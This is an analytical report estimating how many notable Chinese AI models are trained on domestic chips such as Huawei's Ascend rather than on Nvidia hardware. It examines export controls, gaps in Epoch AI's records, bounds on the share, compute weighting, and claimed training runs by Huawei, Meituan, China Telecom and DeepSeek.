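# How many notable Chinese AI models are trained on domestic chips rather than Nvidia's

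## What the share measures and how training hardware is recorded

Developers train AI models on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Chinese developers have long relied on Nvidia, an American company, for most of theirs. Since 2022 the United States has restricted which chips Nvidia may sell in China, and Huawei and several smaller Chinese firms now offer their own accelerators. The share of notable Chinese models trained on these domestic chips is one measure of how far China can build AI without American hardware.

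Nobody knows the exact share of notable Chinese AI models trained on domestic chips, and the answer is a range because the public record names no training chips for most models. Nvidia dominates among the models whose developers do name their chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that over 90% of notable Chinese language models up to 2024 were trained on Western hardware, and *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found that Nvidia still led at Chinese labs. But Chinese chips are increasingly used for pre-training, the most demanding stage of training. In June 2026, Shen wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that he knew of no top Chinese model pre-trained on domestic chips. By December, *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi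 and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-affiliated Global Times, listed China Telecom, ByteDance and Meituan as having each pre-trained a language model on them.

### The chips and their software

Nvidia's A100 was state of the art in 2020, and the H100 succeeded it in 2022. The American export rules of 2022 limited the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips to 600 gigabytes per second. That speed matters in training because thousands of chips work on one model and each has to wait for results from the rest. Nvidia responded with two versions for China, the A800 and the H800. *Where the Chips Fall*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists their speeds as 400 and 300 gigabytes per second. The US restricted both in October 2023, and Nvidia then offered the H20, which Caixin Global (2025) describes as weaker still. The H20 began to require a licence in April 2025, and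 the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) records that the government approved sales that August in return for 15% of the proceeds. A model trained on H800s or H20s counts as foreign-trained, even though Nvidia designed those chips for Chinese buyers.

Huawei's accelerators are called Ascend. Blablová and Rahman give the Ascend 910B, from 2022, a peak speed of 376 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 312 trillion for the A100 and 989 trillion for the H100. The 910C, from 2024, has a nominal peak of 752 trillion, but tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek put it at about 60% of the H100's performance. The newest generation is the Ascend 950. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote speech for Huawei, Xu (2025) described two versions: the 950PR, for recommendation systems and processing users' prompts, and the 950DT, for generating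 text and training, with release planned for the last quarter of 2026. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reported that 950 systems had entered commercial use by September and that Huawei was about to rent out clusters of 1,024 chips for end-to-end training. Ascend-trained models released before the end of 2026 were therefore probably trained mostly on 910-generation chips.

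Huawei's chip names are easy to confuse when compiling records. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, notes that Huawei sold a first-generation model called the "Ascend 910 B", which TSMC of Taiwan made, and then a second-generation series called the "Ascend 910B", which SMIC of China makes. TSMC also made some of the second series. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that it made over two million 910B dies for shell companies acting for Huawei. Place of manufacture is a poor test, so "domestic" here means that a Chinese company designed the chip. Besides Huawei, the Chinese designers include Cambricon, Moore Threads, Hygon, MetaX, Iluvatar, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Alibaba's T-Head.

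A developer cannot simply swap one make of chip for another, because each needs its own software layer between the chip and the training code. Nvidia has documented and refined its layer, CUDA, for well over fifteen years. Huawei released its equivalent, CANN, in 2019, twelve years after CUDA, and developers often describe it as unstable and poorly documented. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to help large customers such as Baidu and Tencent move their CUDA code to CANN. It also promised, in Xu's speech, to open most of CANN's source code by the end of 2025. The user base is still small. Huawei counts 5,270 monthly active developers for its AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

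### Which stage of a model's life counts

Shen divides the work on a model into three stages. In pre-training, which comes first and takes the most computation, the model learns basic patterns from a very large body of data. Post-training takes less computation and shapes the model's behaviour, for instance by fine-tuning it to follow instructions. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests.

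A report that a model "runs on Ascend" may describe only inference, so it does not establish that the model was trained on domestic chips. The distinction matters in China because many teams use different chips for the two tasks. Blablová and Rahman found teams using Ascend chips for inference and saving their limited stock of Nvidia GPUs for large training runs, and they name ByteDance and Tencent as two companies with such plans.

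Models are harder to classify when pre-training and post-training use different chips. If a developer pre-trains a model on Nvidia chips and fine-tunes it on Ascend, the model counts as mixed, even though Nvidia's chips may have done nearly all the computation. Other models are mixed because a developer used two makes within one project. Ríos and colleagues classify Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which was trained on both Ascend and Nvidia hardware, as mixed without distinguishing what each was used for.

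### What Epoch AI records

Counts of notable models usually start from *Data on AI Models* (2025), a public database kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. An automated search looks for new releases every week, and staff add others from academic papers, company announcements, news coverage and benchmark results. In late November 2026 the database held 3,731 models, of which Epoch AI had marked 1,128 as notable.

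To earn that label a model has to meet at least one of these criteria, as Epoch AI defines them:

- over 5,000 citations;
- more than a million users a month;
- the best results of its time on some task, usually shown on an established benchmark;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model trained to date, whichever is greater;
- historical significance;
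- equivalent notability in the judgement of Epoch's staff.

The criteria have changed. Epoch AI still gives 1,000 citations as the threshold on an older page, so counts of "notable" models made at different times may not cover the same kind of model.

The cost threshold is also designed to rise with the cost of the most expensive model to date. Once any model has cost more than $100 million, the threshold is 1% of the record rather than the $1 million floor. A $2 million training run would qualify when the record is $100 million but not when it is $500 million, because the threshold would then be $5 million. This could matter for domestic chips, because training runs on them have tended to be small. In mid-2025 Blablová and Rahman observed that Huawei's own disclosed runs had used only several thousand chips, compared with hundreds of thousands for frontier training. A model trained cheaply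 can still qualify through its citations, users or benchmark scores, but otherwise it isn't counted. If the models excluded this way use Chinese chips more often than expensive ones do, the share among notable models will be lower than the share among all Chinese models.

The database's "Training hardware" field accepts more than one entry, so it can show that a model was trained on a mix of chips. Staff check the entries against another Epoch AI database, which describes over 180 accelerators. The field records the type of chip but not the stage at which the developer used it. In late November 2026, Epoch AI had filled it in for 1,199 of the 3,731 models, or 32%. That percentage covers all models from all countries, notable or not, so the disclosure rate for Chinese models could be higher or lower. Ríos and colleagues found that Epoch's records include the hardware for only 38% of notable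 models whose developers keep the weights closed.

In its analysis of Chinese models, Epoch AI labels a model "Developed in China" if at least one of its developers has its headquarters in the People's Republic. A model developed jointly by a Beijing university and an Australian one therefore counts as Chinese, even if they trained it on Nvidia chips in Australia. Epoch AI applied this rule to a January 2025 snapshot of 2,233 models and counted 485 as Chinese.

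According to the same analysis, coverage may be worse for Chinese models because the team has more difficulty finding releases through Chinese-language sources, though it believes the problem is limited at the frontier. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months. Both gaps probably lower the measured share of models trained on domestic chips. Ríos and colleagues note that some information on training hardware appears only in Chinese-language announcements, and recent models from lesser-known labs tend to enter the database late. A count made in December 2026 will therefore be least complete for the months in which domestic pre-training was growing.

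### From records to a share

The notable Chinese models in a set fall into four groups by training chips. D is the number of domestic-only models, M the number of mixed models, N the number trained only on foreign chips, and U the number of undisclosed models, for which no public source names the training chips. The total is T = D + M + N + U.

The simplest share is D/(D+M+N), which leaves out the undisclosed models. The true share of all T models is between D/T, if no undisclosed model is domestic-only, and (D+U)/T, if all of them are. Counting mixed models as domestic adds M to each numerator. The table shows the shares with and without this addition for an invented set of 100 models with D = 4, M = 6, N = 30 and U = 60.

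| | Domestic-only models | Domestic-only and mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of disclosed models | D/(D+M+N) = 10% | (D+M)/(D+M+N) = 25% |
| Lower bound | D/T = 4% | (D+M)/T = 10% |
| Upper bound | (D+U)/T = 64% | (D+M+U)/T = 70% |

Counting mixed models as domestic raises the disclosed share from 10% to 25%. It also raises both bounds by M/T (six percentage points here). The gap between the bounds stays at U/T (60 points here), and only more disclosure can narrow it.

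The share of disclosed models always falls within the bounds, but it equals the true share only if the undisclosed models resemble the disclosed ones. Write q for the fraction of undisclosed models that are domestic-only. The true share is then

(D + qU)/T.

If q is 10%, the same as among the disclosed models, the overall share in the invented set is also 10%. If q is 30%, the overall share is 22%. Developers have different reasons for not disclosing Nvidia hardware and Chinese hardware, so there is no good basis for assuming that q matches the disclosed share.

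### Weighting by training compute

All these formulas weight models equally, so a small research model counts as much as a company's flagship, which may have taken a hundred times the computation. A measure of how much of China's training work domestic chips do should instead weight each model by its training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP).

Let C_D be the combined training compute of the domestic-only models, and define C_M, C_N and C_U in the same way for the other groups. The compute-weighted share of disclosed models is C_D/(C_D + C_M + C_N). If C_T is the sum of all four, the corresponding bounds are C_D/C_T and (C_D + C_U)/C_T. Weighting by compute also makes it possible to split a mixed model. If domestic chips did a known fraction of its training compute, that fraction of the compute can be added to the numerator, but the database has no field for this split.

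The domestic share by number of models can differ widely from the share by training compute. Suppose six developers each train a model with 10^23 FLOP on Chinese chips alone, and four others each train one with 5 × 10^24 FLOP on Nvidia chips alone. The domestic share is 60% by number, but by compute it is 6 × 10^23 out of 2.06 × 10^25, or about 3%. If one more developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP on Chinese chips, the share by number rises only to 64%, while the share by compute rises to 51%. A single large domestic run can therefore raise the compute share more than dozens of small ones.

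The weights are themselves estimates. Epoch AI uses Llama 2, a model from the American company Meta, to illustrate two ways of calculating them. The first multiplies the hours of chip time by the chip's peak speed and by its utilization (the share of that speed that does useful work), which gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The second multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data and then by six, which gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The second method requires no knowledge of the chips, so even a model whose chips are undisclosed can have a weight if its developer publishes its size and the amount of training data. Still, the database had a compute figure for only 38% of its models in late November 2026.

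The available figures are rough. Epoch AI treats its "Confident" records as accurate within a factor of three and its "Speculative" ones within a factor of thirty. In the invented example, a threefold error in the compute estimate for the one large domestic run could put the compute-weighted share anywhere from 27% to 75%.

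## Counts of models by training hardware

Researchers published counts of models by training hardware in 2023, 2025 and 2026. The counts cover different kinds of model, and only the 2023 count comes with a table showing the training hardware of every Chinese model included.

### Twenty-six large models from 2020 to 2022

In *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, Ding and Xiao (2023) studied 26 Chinese language and multimodal models released between December 2020 and November 2022. They found that only 3 were explicitly described as trained without Nvidia GPUs. The most popular chips were Nvidia's A100 and its predecessor, the V100. Ding and Xiao aimed to select the most significant models, judged by parameter count and training compute, and supplemented the published papers with interviews at leading Chinese labs.

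The three they name are PanGu-α, ERNIE 3.0 Titan and BaGuaLu, but their own table contradicts this. According to the table, Baidu trained ERNIE 3.0 Titan on its own V100s as well as on Ascend 910s at Peng Cheng Lab, a government-backed laboratory in Shenzhen. The text also leaves out Zidong Taichu, for which the table lists only Ascend chips. The two slips cancel out, so a row-by-row count still gives three domestic-only models:

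| Training chips | Number | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia only | 15 | CPM, M6, WenLan 1.0, GLM, ConSERT, CogView, M6-T, ERNIE 3.0, PLATO-XL, M6-10T, WenLan 2.0, NÜWA, GLM-130B, Taiyi-Stable Diffusion, AR-LDM |
| Chinese only | 3 | PanGu-α, Zidong Taichu, BaGuaLu |
| Mixed | 1 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan |
| Undisclosed | 7 | PLUG, CPM-2, Yuan 1.0, ERNIE-ViLG, CogVideo, AltDiffusion, ALM 1.0 |

Of the 19 models with disclosed hardware, three (15.8%) were trained only on domestic chips. Among all 26 models, the share is between 11.5% and 38.5%, depending on how many of the seven with undisclosed hardware were also trained only on domestic chips. Counting ERNIE 3.0 Titan as domestic raises the share among models with disclosed hardware to 21.1% and the range for all 26 to between 15.4% and 42.3%.

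Two of the models with undisclosed hardware probably used Nvidia chips. Alibaba originally planned to train PLUG on 128 Nvidia A100s for 120 days, then cut the run to 35 days on its own cloud. If it still used A100s, the domestic share among models with disclosed hardware falls to 15.0% and the upper bound to 34.6%. Yuan 1.0, from the server maker Inspur, used 2,128 "GPUs" of an unnamed make. Huawei calls its accelerators NPUs, so Nvidia is the likelier supplier here too. Counting both models as Nvidia-trained lowers the figures to 14.3% and 30.8%.

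Even that upper bound is probably much too high for these years, because a developer that had trained a model on Chinese chips alone had good reason to say so. Ding and Xiao found that Chinese companies proudly advertised domestic hardware. Baidu's researchers emphasised the Ascend chips behind ERNIE 3.0 Titan even though the company had also used Nvidia's. The incentive may have weakened since. Blablová and Rahman warn that American export controls effectively blacklist the use of Chinese AI hardware anywhere in the world, so a company that adopts Huawei's chips risks sanctions.

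Huawei released PanGu-α, one of the three models trained only on domestic chips, in April 2021, having developed it with Peng Cheng Lab, Peking University and the company Recurrent AI. The largest version had 207 billion parameters and was trained on 2,048 Ascend 910s using Huawei's MindSpore software. The team stopped training after 40 billion tokens, which Ding and Xiao take as evidence that a shortage of computing power hurt some Chinese models. By comparison, Baidu trained ERNIE 3.0, which has about a twentieth of the parameters, on 375 billion tokens with 384 Nvidia V100s.

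The Chinese Academy of Sciences released Zidong Taichu, a model for text, images and audio, in September 2021. Its entry in the table omits the number of chips and the training time.

BaGuaLu, from April 2022, is a borderline case. Researchers from Tsinghua University, Alibaba and two state-backed institutes trained it on the New Generation Sunway supercomputer in Wuxi. The processors are Chinese, but they belong to a machine for scientific computing and are not AI accelerators. (According to the table, the model had 14.5 trillion parameters. The 174 trillion given in some descriptions was the most the system could train.) The sample is so small that excluding BaGuaLu lowers the disclosed share by almost five percentage points, to 2 of 18, or 11.1%, with bounds of 8% and 36%.

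The sample is also too small to show change over time. Two of the 14 disclosed models from 2021 are domestic-only, as is one of the four from 2022, BaGuaLu.

Some of the Nvidia models are an odd fit for a list of China's most significant large models, though each counts as much as PanGu-α in the totals. ConSERT has 345 million parameters and took a few minutes to train on a single V100. AR-LDM, trained on eight A100s, is a joint project of Alibaba and two Canadian institutions. Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's laboratory, developed NÜWA with Peking University.

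Weighting by compute would fix this, but the compute figures are unreliable. The table has figures for 15 of the 19 disclosed models. Its entry for ERNIE 3.0 Titan is 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, but the text reports 3,634 days of work at 10^15 operations per second, or 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Its entry for ERNIE 3.0 is 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP, but an estimate from the model's parameters and tokens gives about 2.3 × 10^22, nearly ten thousand times as much. Correcting just these two entries lowers PanGu-α's share of the total from 25% to 11%.

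### Notable language models from 2017 to 2024

Using Epoch AI's database, Blablová and Rahman reported in July 2025 that over 90% of the 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on "Western hardware". That category is broader than Nvidia, since Google and AMD also make accelerators. Excluding joint American, Australian and British projects, they say only that a "clear majority" relied on Nvidia GPUs.

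It isn't clear what the 90% is a percentage of. If it covers all 130 models, Epoch AI must have recorded Western chips for at least 118 of them. That would be an unusually high rate of disclosure. The hardware field is filled in for only about a third of the whole database, and the rate was 73% even in Ding and Xiao's sample, where most models came with research papers. Blablová and Rahman do not explain how they treated models with an empty hardware field.

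The 90% figure most likely excludes models whose training hardware is unknown. Suppose Epoch AI knew the hardware of 38% of the 130 models, the rate that Ríos and colleagues report for closed notable models worldwide. The 90% would then describe 49 models, at least 45 of them trained on Western chips and at most four on anything else. The hardware of the other 81 would be unknown, so the share of all 130 models trained at least partly on Chinese chips could in principle be as high as 65%, though nothing suggests that it was anywhere near that.

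Some of the entries may also be assumptions. When a developer does not report its hardware, Epoch AI allows its staff to guess it from the institution and the year in order to estimate compute. Epoch AI gives the example of assuming that Google used its own accelerators, called TPUs. Staff may never enter these guesses in the hardware field. If they did, the obvious guess for a Chinese lab in most of these years would have been Nvidia, and the 90% would partly reflect guesswork. The figure is best read as a share of models with known hardware.

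Pooling eight years also hides any recent change. The earliest Chinese chip in Blablová and Rahman's timeline of leading accelerators is Huawei's Ascend 910A, from 2019, so developers in 2017 and 2018 had no comparable domestic chip. The domestic share for 2023 and 2024 alone could be well above the eight-year average.

The figure of over 90% also applies only to notable language models, not to all Chinese ones. Epoch AI says Chinese models have historically been less likely to qualify as notable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey that uses the same data, cautions that the notable set is curated by hand and is "not a census".

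### Which model was the first trained only on Chinese chips?

Blablová and Rahman also write that the first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware appeared in January 2024, referring to Spark 3.5, a language model from iFlytek, a company known for speech recognition. PanGu-α came out almost three years earlier.

News reports from January and February 2024 support a more modest claim. In *iFlytek's upgraded AI model 'better than GPT-4 Turbo' in 3 areas*, Gong (2024) reported for the state broadcaster CGTN that iFlytek trained Spark 3.5 for over 90 days on Feixing-1, a domestic hardware platform it had set up with Huawei in October 2023. Xinhua's *Stronger computing power lays solid foundation for China's digital economy* (2024) described the model as completely trained with domestic computing power. Caixin's *Daily Tech Roundup* (2024) used the headline "Iflytek Releases First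 Upgraded AI Model Trained Entirely on Chinese Chips", but "first" could easily mean iFlytek's first, so the headline is weak evidence for a claim about the whole country.

Restricting the claim to language models does not make it correct, because PanGu-α is one. Excluding chips made in Taiwan does not help either, because TSMC made chips for both the first Ascend generation and the later 910B series, so that test might exclude Spark 3.5 as well as PanGu-α. Blablová and Rahman themselves list the Ascend 910A as a Chinese chip and mention in a note that Huawei has trained language models on Ascend.

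January 2024 is wrong as the general starting point for domestic-only models, because PanGu-α, Zidong Taichu and BaGuaLu came earlier. Those three all came from projects that involved universities or state-backed institutes, so Spark 3.5 may still have been the first domestic-only model behind a major commercial chatbot. The earlier models also raise a doubt about the 90% figure. If Epoch AI had no hardware recorded for PanGu-α, or did not class it as notable, it may have missed other early models trained on Ascend.

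### Popular open models in 2026

In the most recent count, Ríos and colleagues took the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in early May 2026. Hugging Face is the main website for sharing open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download), and several of the researchers work for the company. Of the 3,876 models in their results, 1,581 (41%) showed signs of Nvidia hardware, and more than 40% showed no sign of any chip. That leaves at most 2,325 models with signs of any chip, and Nvidia appeared in at least 68% of those.

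These totals cover models worldwide, so the Chinese share can't be worked out from them. Most of the leading American and Chinese developers had trained at least one model on Nvidia chips. Among the notable labs, only Zhipu AI, a Beijing company, mentioned Ascend in its training documentation. DeepSeek did not mention Ascend in its model cards (the descriptions that accompany downloads) or technical reports, although press reports widely linked its training to those chips.

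A computer program classified each model by searching up to three documents: the model card, any linked research paper and any linked GitHub repository. Certain words counted as strong evidence of a make of chip. For Nvidia they included "cuda", the name of its software layer, and for Huawei "ascend", "mindspore", "cann" and the Chinese name for Ascend. Strong evidence could end the search. If the program found only weaker evidence, such as the name of a particular chip, it passed the material to a language model, which had to give a definite answer.

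The weak point is the word "cuda". PyTorch, the most widely used software for building neural networks, uses that word in code to refer to an Nvidia GPU, so it often appears in instructions for running a finished model. If a lab trained a model on Ascend chips and then published sample code for users with Nvidia GPUs, the program could find "cuda" in the sample, record Nvidia as the training hardware and stop before it reached any mention of Ascend. It could also miss the Chinese chips when a model was trained on both kinds.

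A repository may also cause the opposite mistake by mentioning Ascend only to explain how to run the trained model on it. But far more sample code is written for Nvidia's chips than for Huawei's, so the errors probably make Nvidia's total too high. The program also had no search terms for Alibaba's T-Head chips, although Ríos and colleagues cite reports that Alibaba trains models on them.

Ríos and colleagues supplement the automated search with a map of labs and chips drawn from public reports, in which Chinese developers appear to use a wider range of chips. For example, DeepSeek trained its V3 model exclusively on Nvidia hardware, but reportedly used both Nvidia and Huawei chips for V4. The map connects a lab to a chip if at least one public source does, and they call it a "floor estimate". It does not show whether a lab used Ascend for one small model or for most of its work.

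Ríos and colleagues infer that fewer developers of closed models disclose their hardware than Epoch AI's 38% suggests, because some of the entries come from sources other than the developers.

### Why the counts do not form a trend

Domestic chips account for 16% of the disclosed models in Ding and Xiao's sample, which covers 2020 to 2022, and under 10% of those in Epoch AI's, which covers 2017 to 2024. Because the first period falls within the second, the lower figure is not evidence that domestic chips lost ground. The way the researchers chose the models could explain the gap. Ding and Xiao looked for very large models, and in those years the very large training runs on domestic chips depended on state-backed projects with access to an Ascend cluster or the Sunway machine. Epoch AI also includes models for their citations, users or benchmark results, which brings in many smaller ones that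 a university could train on a few Nvidia GPUs.

The 2026 audit cannot extend the time series either. It covers all countries and identifies hardware by keyword search. It also selects models by downloads, so an old model that people still download counts as much as a new one.

In all three counts, Nvidia was the most common supplier among models with known hardware. The evidence for a recent shift toward domestic chips is weaker. Ríos and colleagues conclude that Chinese developers increasingly mix in domestic chips, but their evidence for China is mainly reports about particular labs, and they give no percentage. They also plot closed notable models over time, using Epoch AI's data, and say that Ascend appears from 2023. Ding and Xiao's table lists three models trained wholly or partly on Ascend in 2021, so the starting date for Ascend use depends on which models one includes.

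No yearly count of notable Chinese models by training hardware appears to have been published, though one would settle much of this question. A researcher could build one from Epoch AI's data, which anyone can download, but it would need to show models whose training hardware is undisclosed separately for each year. Market figures are a poor substitute because a chip's market share can differ from its share of model training. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported that Nvidia kept its lead in the largest training runs even after domestic chips had passed half of the Chinese total.

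The counts also end before the latest domestic-chip training runs that Chi and Xu list. Meituan finished training LongCat-2.0 in June 2026, a month after Ríos and colleagues took their sample, and China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview in December.

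## What developers say about individual training runs

Since the start of 2025, at least five Chinese developers have said that they trained models on domestic chips: Huawei, Zhipu, Meituan, China Telecom and ByteDance. Some of these claims are better documented than others. Huawei's technical reports give chip counts, as does *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), from China Telecom's Xingchen AGI Lab. The model card for Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* mentions only "AI ASIC superpods", meaning large clusters of specialised AI chips. The evidence for ByteDance is a single sentence in Chi and Xu's article.

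The table also includes *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), in which engineers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute describe further training of a DeepSeek model. Most of the models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters (the "active" ones) for each token.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Domestic chips | Stage covered | Source | Technical report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | April 2025 | 135bn | 8,192 Ascend | Pre- and post-training | Huawei | Yes |
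| Pangu Ultra MoE | May 2025 | 718bn | About 6,000 Ascend | Pre-training | Huawei | Yes |
| GLM-Image | January 2026 | 16bn | Ascend, number not given | All training, according to Zhipu | Zhipu's announcement | No |
| LongCat-2.0 | June 2026 | 1.6tn (48bn active) | Over 50,000, make not given | All training | Meituan's model card and announcement | No chip named |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, adapted in Shenzhen | June 2026 | 1.6tn | At least 1,000 Ascend 910C | Post-training only | *SLAI T-Rex*; Shenzhen government | Yes, except the chip count |
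| Xing4.0-29B-A4B | 2026 | 29bn (4bn active) | Ascend, number not given | All training | *TeleChat to Xing4* | Yes |
| Xing4.1-Preview | November 2026 | 285bn (17bn active) | 8,192 Ascend 910C | Pre-training | *TeleChat to Xing4* | Yes |
| Seed-OSS, version not given | Reported December 2026 | Not given | Make and number not given | Pre-training | Chi and Xu | No |

Huawei's two models are among the best documented, though Huawei also has the most to gain from saying it trained them on domestic chips, because it sells the chips. It trained all 135 billion parameters of Pangu Ultra on 13.2 trillion tokens. This was a very large run, at about 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the estimate for LongCat-2.0 a year later.

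GLM-Image is harder to classify. Zhipu presents it as trained entirely on Ascend chips, but initialised the larger of its two parts from an existing language model, GLM-4-9B. If Zhipu trained GLM-4-9B on Nvidia chips, GLM-Image is, strictly speaking, a mixed model.

Chi and Xu write that ByteDance's research division confirmed domestic pre-training for the "Seed-OSS series", without naming a version. ByteDance released the first model in the series, with 36 billion parameters, in August 2025. If the statement refers to that model, a large commercial lab pre-trained a language model on Chinese chips well before Meituan did and didn't disclose it for more than a year. If it refers to a later version, it adds no evidence of domestic pre-training in 2025. The statement also doesn't identify the chips ByteDance used for post-training, so Seed-OSS can't yet be counted as trained only on domestic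 chips.

*China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (Faisal, 2026) links the model in China Telecom's report to Xing4.1-Preview, a name the report does not use. The designs match, with 45 layers and 256 experts, eight of which process each token. Faisal's article, dated 29 November, puts the release a few days before the early-December date that Chi and Xu give.

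The model's design is modest evidence for the claim. The 910C is strong at multiplying matrices but relatively weak at other arithmetic and at moving data to and from memory, so China Telecom's engineers chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones, which raised training throughput by about 10%. A team training on Nvidia chips would have had less reason to make that choice, although it also speeds up inference on Ascend. The engineers report their other improvements as relative gains too, such as 5–10% from managing the host processors better, so readers can't calculate from these figures how long the run took.

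### Could 50,000 domestic chips have trained LongCat-2.0?

Meituan, a company best known for food delivery, released LongCat-2.0 on 30 June 2026. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, tested whether the training run was feasible. They began with the usual approximation for training compute:

6 × 48 billion active parameters × 35 trillion tokens ≈ 1.0×10²⁵ FLOP.

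The formula ignores some of the work, such as routing tokens between experts, so the result is only a rough estimate.

They then assumed chips of the Ascend 910B class running at 30% model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the figure Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra MoE. With a peak of 376 trillion operations per second, one chip would do about 9.7×10¹⁸ useful operations a day. The whole run would take just over a million chip-days, or 21 days on 50,000 chips.

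No cluster that large runs without interruption, so Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assumed that the chips would make progress for 40% to 75% of the elapsed time, which gives a range of roughly 28 to 52 days. Their central estimate is about 33 days, which corresponds to the chips making progress just over 60% of the time.

The estimated training time for LongCat-2.0 depends heavily on utilization. The Shenzhen engineers who adapted DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached only 11.67% utilization on the 910C with an open-source training recipe before they tuned it. At that rate, training LongCat-2.0 would have taken about 86 days.

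Meituan's own figures are close to the central estimate. 杨 (2026) reports a steady throughput of over 1 trillion tokens a day in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, an article for the Chinese technology site DoNews. At 1 trillion tokens a day, 35 trillion tokens take 35 days. *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's blog post by the browser company Tabbit, gives the duration as "more than a month". Meituan's phrase "millions of accelerator-days" is less consistent with these figures, since 50,000 chips running for 35 days make only 1.75 million.

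To process 1 trillion tokens a day on 50,000 chips, each chip must do about 67 trillion useful operations per second, or 18% of a 910B's peak. This throughput figure is for steady running and should already exclude most of the lost time, so Meituan's MFU may have been nearer 18% than 30%. However, *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, by xyzlabs, repeats a Chinese article's figure of over 30%. The throughput and MFU figures can both be right only if the cluster processed about 1.7 trillion tokens a day or Meituan used fewer than 50,000 chips at a time.

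The claim is therefore feasible, but that doesn't establish who made the chips, because about 19,000 Nvidia H800s with the same utilization and share of lost time would also have finished in 33 days.

### Which chip Meituan used

*Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) reports that Meituan did not name its chip supplier but credited the Huawei Collective Communication Library, which handles data exchange between chips, with making training more stable. This is the best clue to the supplier, and it makes it very likely that the chips were Huawei's Ascend.

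It is less certain which generation of chip Meituan used. Meituan described memory as its main bottleneck and said that each accelerator had less than the 80 gigabytes of an H800. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham took this to rule out the 910C, which has 128 gigabytes, and the 950 series, which has at least 112, leaving the 910B, which has 64.

But the argument against the 910C depends on how Meituan counts devices. A 910C consists of two dies, each with 64 gigabytes of memory, and engineers often treat each die as a separate device. The Shenzhen team, for example, gives the capacity of "each Ascend 910C NPU" as 64 gigabytes. If Meituan did the same, its memory limit matches that of a 910C.

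The size of Meituan's superpods also suggests that it used Huawei's 910C chips. Each superpod contained up to 48 machines. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 of these chips, which at eight per machine is also 48 machines. This evidence is circumstantial, and neither company has confirmed that Meituan used the 910C.

Whether the chips are 910Bs or 910Cs makes little difference to the calculation if the 50,000 are dies, because one 910C die has the same nominal speed as a 910B. If they are complete 910Cs, the estimate falls to about 17 days, which is hard to reconcile with "more than a month" unless utilization was very low.

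Meituan did not disclose most of the details needed to settle these questions: the supplier, the exact duration, the utilization, the failure rate, and the time spent saving progress and recovering from faults. According to 杨's article, Meituan's team cut daily failures by more than 70% and raised model FLOPs utilization (MFU) by a factor of 1.5, but without starting values it is hard to tell from either figure how well the cluster ran.

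### DeepSeek's disputed hardware

DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, according to its technical report. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips for its next model. According to these sources, DeepSeek had persistent technical problems and never completed a successful training run on Ascend, even though Huawei sent engineers to help. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept Huawei's chips for inference. DeepSeek has not published its own account.

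DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 and said that it had optimised the model for Ascend. Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 systems would support it. According to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had made some use of Ascend in training. None of this shows which chips DeepSeek used for pre-training, since "training" could refer to fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Shen, by contrast, wrote in June that V4-Pro had used domestic chips only for inference.

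According to a leaked transcript of a July 2026 meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that this many could handle DeepSeek's inference and much of its post-training.

They might also have been enough for pre-training. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters. If DeepSeek trained it on as many tokens as Meituan used, 16,000 of the 910C chips could have finished in a little under two months, under the assumptions used for LongCat-2.0. But it isn't clear that DeepSeek had the chips before April.

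DeepSeek's choice of number format is a reason to doubt that it pre-trained V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek trains its models in FP8, an 8-bit format that saves memory and computation. The Ascend 910C does not support FP8 natively. The 950 series does, but Huawei did not plan to release the training version until the end of 2026. Nvidia is therefore the likelier supplier for V4's pre-training, but this is an inference, and a database should still list the chips as "undisclosed". If both Reuters's report about Ascend and the inference about Nvidia are right, V4 is a mixed model.

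The best-documented use of Ascend chips with V4 took place outside DeepSeek. Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Huawei, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute and two other institutions had post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. The chip count comes from a social media post by the Shenzhen government.

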